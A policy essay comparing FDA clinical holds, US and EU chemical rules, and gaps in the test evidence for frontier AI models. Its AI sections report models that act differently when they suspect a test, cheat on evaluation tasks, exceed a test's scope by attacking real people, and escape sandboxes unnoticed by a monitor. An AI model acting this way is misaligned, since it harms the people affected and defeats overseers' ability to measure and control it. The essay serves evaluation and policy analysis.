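Letting FDA stop a study for missing evidence also gives sponsors a reason to look for problems. If FDA had to show danger to stop a study, a sponsor that suspected a problem would often do better not to investigate, since a bad result would give FDA grounds for a hold. Under the present rule, FDA can stop the study because a safety question is unanswered. Even someone who thinks FDA tolerates too little risk could accept this argument, because it concerns who must look for evidence of risk, not how much risk is acceptable.

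However, a test may not be worth running even if the sponsor can run it more cheaply than anyone else. Vanda complained that its nine-month dog study was not worth running. Sponsors also differ in what they can afford. A university doctor may have no money for a study that a drug company would commission routinely.

These are objections to particular tests more than to the burden itself. They suggest that before FDA asks for a test, it should name the harm the test might reveal and say which result would change its decision. If no result would change the decision, the study should not have to wait for the test.

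### Why reviewers may ask for too much

The third premise is true, but reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious. A reviewer who clears a study that injures 30 people can expect headlines and perhaps a congressional hearing. If the reviewer instead delays a useful drug by six months, the company will complain, but patients seldom will, because most of them will never know they could have had the drug sooner. Asking for more data is the safe choice for the reviewer, who then doesn't have to defend a claim that the drug is dangerous.

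The best-known success of this kind of caution came before clinical holds existed. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly declined to clear the sedative thalidomide for sale because the company's safety evidence was inadequate. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries. Nobody compiles a list of the harmless drugs that reviewers delayed for similar reasons, so this case is little help in judging how often such caution prevents harm.

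Sponsors have the opposite bias. They gain from speed and bear only part of the harm from an injury, so letting them decide would not make the decision neutral. A better remedy is to make delay more visible and harder to justify. Deadlines and written reasons help, and publishing the reasons for holds would also help.

### Whether supplying the data ends the delay

A hold for missing information is easier to defend than an outright refusal because the sponsor can end it by supplying the information. About half of the new INDs that FDA held in fiscal 2013 became active within a year. The rest may have had problems that nobody could fix, or sponsors that ran out of money or interest. The fourth premise is therefore often true, but FDA cannot assume it.

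Missing evidence is most clearly a poor reason to stop a study when each answer leads to another question. Some follow-up questions are legitimate, because a new dog study can reveal a problem that no one had reason to suspect. It is harder to justify a reviewer waiting nine months to ask for something that was just as relevant on day 30. The regulations let FDA continue a hold in either case. A fair procedure would require FDA to explain why it had not made the late request earlier.

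Sometimes no available test could supply the missing information. A hold is then effectively a refusal, and FDA should have to defend it by arguing that the possible harm is too serious to accept.

### Weighing a test against the delay

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion does not account for the patients, who bear much of the harm from waiting and cannot supply the missing data. Most experimental drugs fail, so delaying a trial usually does not delay a cure, but sometimes it does. Whether a missing test is worth the wait depends on the numbers, as an invented example can show.

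Suppose a drug has a 2% chance of a hidden defect that would seriously injure 30 people in a planned study. The expected number of serious injuries from the defect is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. This is an average over many such studies. In about 98 of every 100, the drug would have no defect, and in the other two, the defect would injure 30 people each time.

A laboratory test would catch the defect 80% of the time, and if it did, the sponsor would cancel the study. Running the test first avoids 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 expected injuries and leaves 0.12. Economists call this gain the value of information. It comes entirely from the chance that the result will change a decision, so a test that the sponsor and FDA would both ignore has no value.

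The test is worth waiting for if the delay does less harm than the equivalent of 0.48 serious injuries. Healthy volunteers lose no treatment by waiting, so the delay does them almost no harm. But suppose the participants have a fast-moving disease, and there is a 10% chance that the drug would save 10 of them from a serious decline during the months of delay. Waiting would then cause 0.1 × 10 = 1 serious harm on average, so the study should start without the test.

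The table assumes a delay that costs 0.3 and changes one other figure at a time.

| Version of the example | Expected injuries avoided | Is the test worth the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.48 | Yes |
| The test catches 40% of defects | 0.24 | No |
| The chance of a defect is 0.5% | 0.12 | No |
| The chance of a defect is 5% | 1.2 | Yes |
| Only three people take the drug at first, and all three would be injured by a defect | 0.048 | No |

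With this much loss from delay, the test must catch at least half of defects to be worthwhile, because 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. The last row assumes that the injuries would appear before anyone else took the drug. Starting with a few people works well for a sudden reaction but not for a cancer that takes years to develop.

False alarms also reduce the test's value. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless drugs. The chance of a false alarm is 0.98 × 0.1 = 9.8%, and the chance of a correct one is 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%, so about six out of seven alarms are false. If the sponsor abandons every flagged drug, and losing a harmless one harms patients as much as three injuries would, false alarms do the equivalent of about 0.29 injuries of harm. Added to the harm from the delay, that exceeds the 0.48 the test prevents. A second test could identify many of the false alarms, but it would take more time,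 and a series of such requests can make a hold very long even if each one is reasonable.

The 2% chance of a defect is the hardest figure to supply, because FDA lacks a reliable estimate of it when information is insufficient. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the test would avoid between 0.024 and 2.4 injuries, and the answer would be different at each end. Reviewers can narrow the range by looking at how often similar drugs have caused similar harm. If a new type of drug has no such record, they have to rely more on how bad the worst plausible outcome is and whether doctors could detect and reverse it in time.

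Counting future patients could change the result. If the drug has a one in ten chance of reaching the market and would help 10,000 people a year, a six-month delay means about 500 fewer people benefit on average. Unless the benefit is trivial, that loss far outweighs 0.48 injuries. But FDA's test for a hold concerns the risk to participants, and research ethics does not normally allow investigators to impose unlimited risk on some people so that others can benefit sooner. The potential loss to future patients is still a good reason to ask for a missing test early and to let other parts of the research continue while the sponsor runs it.

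### Missing evidence in US chemical law

Participants in a drug study have usually agreed to take part, and doctors watch them for signs of harm. Neither is true of people who live near a chemical plant or wash their clothes with a new detergent. If missing evidence can justify stopping a study, it seems at least as good a reason to keep a product from the public.

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, does this for new industrial chemicals. A company must notify the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making one. The company can go ahead if EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, but if EPA finds that it does present one, the agency must act to protect against it.

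If EPA instead finds that its information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects on health and the environment, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, without considering costs. It must also issue an order if it lacks enough information and the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, or if large quantities will reach people or the environment.

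EPA's rule for chemicals is stricter than the drug rule in two ways. When information is insufficient, FDA may impose a hold, but EPA must issue an order. And if FDA says nothing for 30 days, an ordinary study can start, whereas a chemical company that hears nothing from EPA generally gets its fee back and has to keep waiting.

The chemical rule is more lenient in another respect. The company can make and sell the chemical while it gathers the missing data, as long as it complies with the order, which resembles a partial hold. The company also does not have to complete a standard set of tests before it notifies EPA. It must submit the information it has and describe what it can reasonably find out, and EPA can order further tests if it needs them to review the notice.

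### How often EPA restricts new chemicals

Congress made these orders mandatory in 2016. Before then, EPA could restrict a new chemical for lack of information but did not have to, and the company could proceed if the 90 days ran out. Companies had submitted 40,151 standard notices since 1979, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders under section 5, equal to about 4% of the number of notices, and companies withdrew 2,082 notices when they faced action.

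About 80% of new chemicals reached the market without a formal risk assessment in those years, according to Senate committee testimony by Michal Ilana Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden (Freedhoff, 2026, *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D*). Sometimes EPA had taken a quick look and felt confident the chemical was safe, but at other times it did not know enough and ran out of time.

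EPA now has to make a finding on every notice. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives these results for June 2016 through August 1, 2025:

| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 787 |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,036 |
| Not allowed, or not allowed until testing is complete | 23 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 475 |

EPA restricted or blocked 57% of these chemicals, not counting withdrawn notices. The true effect is probably larger, since some companies withdraw a notice when they learn what restrictions EPA has in mind. EPA blocked only about 1%, and an appeals court later threw out nine of the 23 orders.

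The totals combine insufficient information with the other findings that lead to restrictions, so the share based on missing evidence alone is unknown. When EPA estimated the paperwork its rules create, it allowed for about 20 orders a year that trigger testing, compared with 271 standard notices. If that is about right, EPA usually responds to uncertainty by limiting exposure and only occasionally by requiring the company to do more testing.

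An order can limit how much of the chemical enters rivers, require workers to wear protective gloves or confine the company to the uses it described. EPA generally also issues a rule requiring any other company to notify the agency before using the chemical outside those terms (GAO, *New Chemicals Program*, 2025). GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.

### The industry's complaint

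In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), Engler, a former EPA chemist speaking for an industry coalition, argued that good data often make no difference to whether the EPA restricts a chemical. He said the agency restricts almost any chemical with more than a low hazard because someone might one day use it carelessly. Unless testing shows a low hazard, he said, there is "no way to test out of a restriction", so companies avoid paying for tests.

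One of Engler's examples is a biodegradable laundry ingredient that could harm aquatic life. The known processing site would have exceeded EPA's level of concern only if a company had used seven times the entire annual production there. EPA restricted the ingredient anyway, reasoning that someone could exceed the level in the future.

Engler mainly criticizes the finding that a chemical "may present" a risk, but the criticism could also apply to the finding that information is insufficient. The argument for putting the burden on companies assumes that they can meet it by supplying data. They cannot do so if they must prove that nobody will ever misuse a chemical, because no toxicity study can show that.

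The evidence for the complaint comes largely from Engler's own clients. Engler also says that 85% of EPA's decisions include restrictions, while EPA's figures show 57%. The difference probably comes mainly from chemicals that EPA found unlikely to be dangerous but still covered with a rule on new uses.

Delay is easier to document. According to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review in late May had passed the 90-day deadline, and 307 had waited more than a year. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays and six said that the process gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO warned that the sample was too small to represent the industry. Still, the advantage for older chemicals matters because a delay can keep people exposed to a product that is worse than its replacement.

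Missing data does not seem to be the main cause of the delays. Of 427 notices under review in August 2025, EPA was waiting for more information from the company in 61 cases and for the company's signature on an order in 72. The other 294 were waiting on EPA. Freedhoff says that the program has had about half the resources it needs, and that the office administering the law has since lost about 40 of its roughly 360 staff. A chemical stays blocked until EPA acts, so staff shortages hold up even companies that have supplied everything the agency asked for.

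Companies also submit far fewer chemicals than they used to. EPA received 589 standard notices in fiscal 2015 and 167 in fiscal 2024. Engler blames the restrictions and the uncertainty. But the steepest drop came in fiscal 2019, when EPA also raised its fees sharply, so the new standard may not have caused the whole decline.

### What critics fear from a higher standard of proof

In January 2026, Republicans on a House committee released a draft bill that would change the standard. Woodruff (2026), in *Testimony before the House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee on Environment*, explained that under the bill EPA could no longer act on insufficient information alone, but would also have to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. Woodruff, who studies the health effects of chemicals at the University of California, San Francisco, called this a "classic catch-22" because EPA would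 need the missing data to justify asking for it.

Under that standard, EPA could not restrict a chemical with a 40% chance of posing a significant cancer risk. Woodruff argued that companies would also learn to avoid testing, since the less anyone knew about a chemical, the harder it would be for EPA to reach the threshold. Freedhoff similarly warned that, under a Senate draft, EPA might be unable to request hazard data unless it was already sure the chemical was probably dangerous.

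History gives this prediction some support. GAO reported in 2005 that companies did not have to test new chemicals before EPA reviewed them, and generally did not do so voluntarily. For chemicals already on the market, the law put most of the burden on EPA to justify requiring tests. By 2006, according to GAO, the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when its reviews began in 1979.

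A court has since rejected one version of the catch-22 for existing chemicals. The Vinyl Institute, a trade group, argued that EPA could not order a study of a solvent's effects on birds without first showing that birds were exposed to it at potentially toxic levels. The court held that EPA needed to show only that the information was necessary for its risk evaluation, the National Law Review reports. FDA is in a similar position when it imposes a hold for missing information.

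Engler and Woodruff describe opposite faults that both discourage testing. Companies have little reason to test if good data cannot lift a restriction, and even less if a lack of data prevents one. The insufficient-information ground encourages testing only if missing evidence leads to a restriction and reassuring evidence lifts it.

The present standard will probably survive for now. Aidala wrote in November that Congress might renew EPA's authority to charge fees before the end of the year but would probably not make more substantive changes (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026). Environmental groups are meanwhile challenging individual approvals. Two of them sued EPA in August over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026).

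### The EU's "no data, no market" rule

The European Union avoids some of these disputes by setting out most of the required evidence in advance. Its main chemicals regulation, adopted in 2006 and known as REACH, has an article titled "No data, no market". A company generally may not make or import one metric ton or more of a substance a year until it has registered it with the required data. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tons a year. The regulator can require the standard data without showing that a substance is dangerous or even suspicious.

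A company can therefore plan its testing before it applies, which is harder when the regulator decides case by case what is sufficient. Engler says some companies now launch new chemicals abroad instead of in the United States, "even in the European Union under REACH". That suggests predictable requirements can matter more to a company than light ones, although other differences between the two systems could also explain the choice.

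The rule is less strict than its title suggests. When a company registers a substance, the EU's chemicals agency first checks that the file is complete, not whether the data are sound, and later examines only a share of files in depth. For some of the longest and most expensive studies, the company can submit a testing proposal and sell the substance while it waits for a decision and then for the results. The company must set out interim safety measures, much as a US company must follow EPA's order.

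Quantity is also only a rough guide to danger. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year of a very toxic substance does not have to register it, while one that makes a much safer substance in bulk must submit a large file. FDA's case-by-case approach to drugs is harder for sponsors to predict, but it lets a reviewer reject a poor study before anyone takes the drug. In the EU, a company may already be selling a chemical when the regulator discovers that the company's data are inadequate.

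## What incomplete test evidence means for an AI model

AI developers have no agreed list of required tests, so a reviewer who calls the evidence on a frontier model incomplete has to say what is missing and whether anyone could supply it.

An evidence gap is something a reviewer needs to know to assess a risk but cannot learn from the file. The gap is curable if the developer can close it with a known test, at a known cost and in a known time. A missing three-month dog study is curable. If the reviewer needs to know whether a new drug causes cancer after 20 years of use, the gap is not curable, because nobody has taken the drug for that long.

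Evidence about an AI model can fall short in at least five ways:

- Nobody ran a relevant test.
- Outside testers had too little time or access to reach a conclusion.
- Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability.
- The model may have behaved differently because it suspected a test.
- Nobody tested the safeguards in the form in which the developer will deploy them.

An imprecise estimate is good enough if every value in its range leads to the same decision, as with the liver-injury figures earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could say only that the figure was between 75 and 350 minutes. It still judged the model a low-risk step beyond earlier ones, presumably because even 350 minutes would not have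 changed that judgment.

### When nobody has run the test

In early September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, and only US vetting organizations received the model.

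This gap could have been closed, since UK AISI had the staff and the tests and examined a new OpenAI model at about the same time. The gap may also have been small if the US organizations asked the same questions, because a missing tester matters only if a question about risk went unanswered.

A gap in the evidence is harder to close when the right test is slow and expensive. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model's reasoning version could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution. The most direct way to find out how much a model helps novices is to have them use it in a laboratory.

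*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked through tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

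Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI ran from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better in some intermediate work, such as growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also consistent with no benefit.

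A larger trial could narrow that range. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%. The trial would need a lot of laboratory space, but researchers know the method and could estimate the cost.

### How evidence ages

The bigger problem with the biology trial is that it tested mid-2025 models. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. METR had earlier found that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI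 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those are mostly software tasks, so the increase does not show that a novice with a current model would do better in a laboratory, but it does make the 2025 result a poor basis for assuming that the novice would not.

This is less of a problem for drugs, because the molecule doesn't change during testing. The results of a nine-month dog study still apply to the drug when the study ends. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 and had replaced it with Mythos 5.2 by mid-November, a gap not much longer than the eight weeks the novices spent in the laboratory. A developer could pay for a full trial of one model and have its successor ready before anyone had analyzed the results.

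Reviewers can sometimes reuse evidence from an earlier model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR started from its earlier conclusion that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, then looked for changes in the new model that might undermine that conclusion. The same approach could work for biology if a new model did no better than its predecessor on cheaper tests whose scores correlate with laboratory results. The trial gives reason for caution, because the models that helped novices so little in the laboratory had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests.

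Even the cheaper tests become too easy as models improve. UK AISI has been making its cybersecurity tests harder since 2023 to keep up, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, so tasks that take a person weeks are expensive to calibrate.

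Open-ended work is also harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff had to judge the results because no program can check whether an evaluation is useful. The staff found none of the evaluations useful. This result is evidence about those models, but other experts might have judged the work differently, and a slightly better model might have produced something the staff could not easily grade. For abilities like this one, a developer cannot simply commission an accepted test.

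### Too little time or access

A sponsor may spend years on laboratory work before FDA's 30-day review begins. Outside evaluators of AI models often have less time than FDA and have to run the tests themselves. METR (2026) had 10 business days to query Claude Opus 5.5. It used five tasks to learn whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and it called the evaluation preliminary. It did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably pursues the goals people intend.

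Some evaluators do no testing of their own. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak arguments in it but not worrying results that the company left out. FDA has the same difficulty when a sponsor conceals a study.

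Evaluators can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find the evidence inadequate in places. After reviewing Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found several supporting claims "weak without more analysis and experimentation". A reviewer would have to decide whether the conclusion depends on any of those claims. If it doesn't, the missing experiments are desirable but not needed to assess the risk.

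METR's requests to developers give an idea of what adequate access involves. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI before GPT-5's release. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning, according to METR (2026). OpenAI also supplied setup instructions for its own coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

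Access gaps are usually the easiest to fix because developers already have all of these things. Two more weeks of testing adds a known delay, and a questionnaire takes some staff time. The main obstacle is secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw extensive internal evidence, but that Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors.

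A regulator could close that gap by reading the redacted evidence in confidence, as FDA does with drug companies' manufacturing secrets. But METR also found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Giving a regulator the same documents would not remove that uncertainty.

### Whether testers drew out the model's full ability

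A capability evaluation shows what a model did for particular testers with particular tools. Other users might get more out of the model. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI describes capability claims as "only as strong as the elicitation behind them".

A model's test results can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. A model asked to find a flaw in a large program may fail because its harness lets it read only one file at a time. According to OpenAI's guidance, a standard harness is useful for comparing models under identical conditions but can lead testers to underestimate a model that needs other features to do its best. OpenAI cites GPT-5.5's results on simulated computer networks as a case where the choice of harness could materially change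 the measurement.

The biology trial had a similar problem with its human participants. They received four hours of training in using AI and still struggled to get accurate answers for some tasks. That is realistic for novices, but it does not show how much further someone with more practice would get with the same models.

GPT-5.6 Sol presented a stranger difficulty. When METR tried to measure its time horizon, the model often cheated, meaning it passed tasks by illegitimate means. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in that harness. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains:

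| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Left out of the data | Too uncertain to use |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, while the ends of the range METR gave for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max differ by a factor of less than five. A regulator could use this evidence to argue either that the model can do a 40-hour week of skilled work unaided or that it can't. When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly.

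Developers and testers can partly close elicitation gaps. A developer can pay for more attempts, better tools and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and testers can rewrite tasks to remove the loopholes. This work can be budgeted and scheduled. A developer could meet a demand for a stated amount of effort, but not a demand for proof of the model's maximum ability, because nobody can prove that a more skilled tester would not have got more out of it.

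### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. Suppose also that the result of one test does not affect or predict the others, and that the requests resemble those the model will receive in use. The results are reassuring, but they do not show that the failure rate is zero.

If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such requests, it has a 1 − *p* chance of passing each test and a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300. With a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A model that fails 1% of the time would therefore have a perfect record in about one out of 20 such test runs. Statisticians find the upper limit at 95% confidence by setting the chance of a perfect record to exactly 5%:

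(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true number could be far lower, even zero. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 300 tests about three times out of four, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million requests.

If a model completes *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To lower that limit to one failure in 100,000 requests, the developer would need about 300,000 failure-free tests. A developer can run that many tests automatically, but not with human participants.

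The calculation also overstates the evidence if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 300 tests are 30 scenarios run 10 times each. If the model always responds to the same scenario in the same way, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper limit is about 9.5%.

Unrepresentative tests are worse, because running more of them does not help. Suppose all 300 tests are short conversations, but a tenth of real requests are long jobs that take the model hours. If the model never fails in short conversations but fails in 20% of long jobs, its overall failure rate is 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million requests. That is twice the calculated limit. The developer could run another 30,000 short tests without seeing a failure, and the limit would fall to about 0.01% while the true rate stayed at 2%.

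The mathematics is still correct in that case, but the limit applies only to short conversations. To apply it to real use, a reviewer needs some other reason to believe that the model behaves there as it did in the tests.

### When the model suspects a test

A test can be unrepresentative because the model recognizes it as a test. In a UK AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Alignment evaluations measure how a model chooses to behave, so they are especially likely to mislead if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

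A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily change its behavior as a result. In a hypothetical worst case, the model in the previous example suspects a test in 96% of its 300 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 12 runs then provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a request is real. With no failures in those 12 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 22%, or 220,000 in a million. If suspicion made no difference to the model's behavior, all 300 runs would count and the limit would still be 1%.

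A reviewer therefore needs to know how suspicion of being tested affects a model's behavior. Anthropic has measured part of this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own behavioral tests. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of suspicions that affected a choice.

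Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behavior, decided it could not conclude much about Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version of the model on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo did not believe it could gain much evidence either way "without substantial further experiments", according to a passage Ivanov quotes from the report Anthropic (2026) published with the model.

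Apollo's reason was that the model's good behavior in the tests was little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Because Apollo alleged no fault in the model, this is the closest AI parallel to a hold for insufficient information. More time would probably have helped, but Apollo described the remedy as further experiments, and no standard set exists for this purpose.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation weakens a reassuring test result much more than an alarming one. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a UK AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.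 They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company to see whether any would sabotage safety research. None did, although two often refused to take part in some of the work. But the models could still reliably tell the tests from ordinary use when UK AISI prompted them to. Realism may keep a model from wondering, unprompted, whether it is being tested, but the tests still differ from ordinary use in ways that a more suspicious model could notice.

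Evaluators also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test or is hiding its ability. METR used this method in 2025 to conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The method may become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. As 凤凰网 describes the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason more without writing it down could also suspect a test without leaving any written record.

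For now, developers largely cannot close the gap in evidence that test awareness creates. They can reduce test awareness and measure some of its effects, but no known test establishes that a capable model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is testing it.

### Safeguards that differ from the ones users meet

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, block some answers with a separate filter, and watch accounts for misuse. Testers often switch some of these safeguards off, which makes sense if they want to know what the model can do, because a refusal would hide its ability. But the results then do not show how well the safeguards work.

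The UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people is an example of incomplete test evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested the model with internet access and without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. This is serious evidence about the model, but it does not show how often the safeguards would have stopped the model, because they were off.

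The institute's December results show how much a figure can depend on the test setup. Researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made. This pre-release version had its safeguards off but still refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. None of these figures is the rate for the product customers use, which has safeguards the test left out.

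The developer can mostly close this gap before release by paying people to attack the final model and safeguards together. OpenAI's guidance recommends that evaluators use a setup that draws out the strongest credible attack and report which safeguards they tested. The developer can set the budget and schedule for this testing, but attackers may later invent a method that no tester tried.

Attackers can also keep trying, so an average failure rate can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. If a filter lets through 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Blocking an account after several suspicious requests could cut that chance sharply, but a test of the filter alone would not measure the benefit.

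Any later change to the model or its safeguards can make the test evidence incomplete again, as a change in manufacturing can for a drug. Developers therefore need to record which version testers used and which safeguards were on. METR had both the final and railfree versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could in principle study the model's ability and its restrictions separately.

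## Whether existing AI rules allow a hold for missing evidence

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a rule that clearly lets officials delay an AI model's release because its test evidence is incomplete. In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it relied on a claim of danger for Anthropic's model and on the company's agreement for OpenAI's. EU officials can test a model themselves when a company's information is insufficient. Companies can also hold back their own models under rules they write.

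### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic warned that its first Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and work with developers to design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

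A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. FDA also has 30 days to review an IND, but it can end that period with a hold. If officials reviewing an AI model decide on day 30 that the tests are incomplete, the order gives them no way to stop the release. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that it is unclear what happens to the government's access when the 30 days end.

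The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order ruled out "an FDA for AI" but created a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which such an agency would need. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not reveal that a developer had failed to study whether its model helps novices make a virus.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Secrecy makes this worse for developers, who may not know what the government wants to see unless officials choose to tell them. Vanda could at least find the nine-month dog study in published guidance.

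The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release, which would make officials less likely to rely on tests of an outdated version.

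The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. The case for checking evidence before release is in one way stronger for these models, because a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one.

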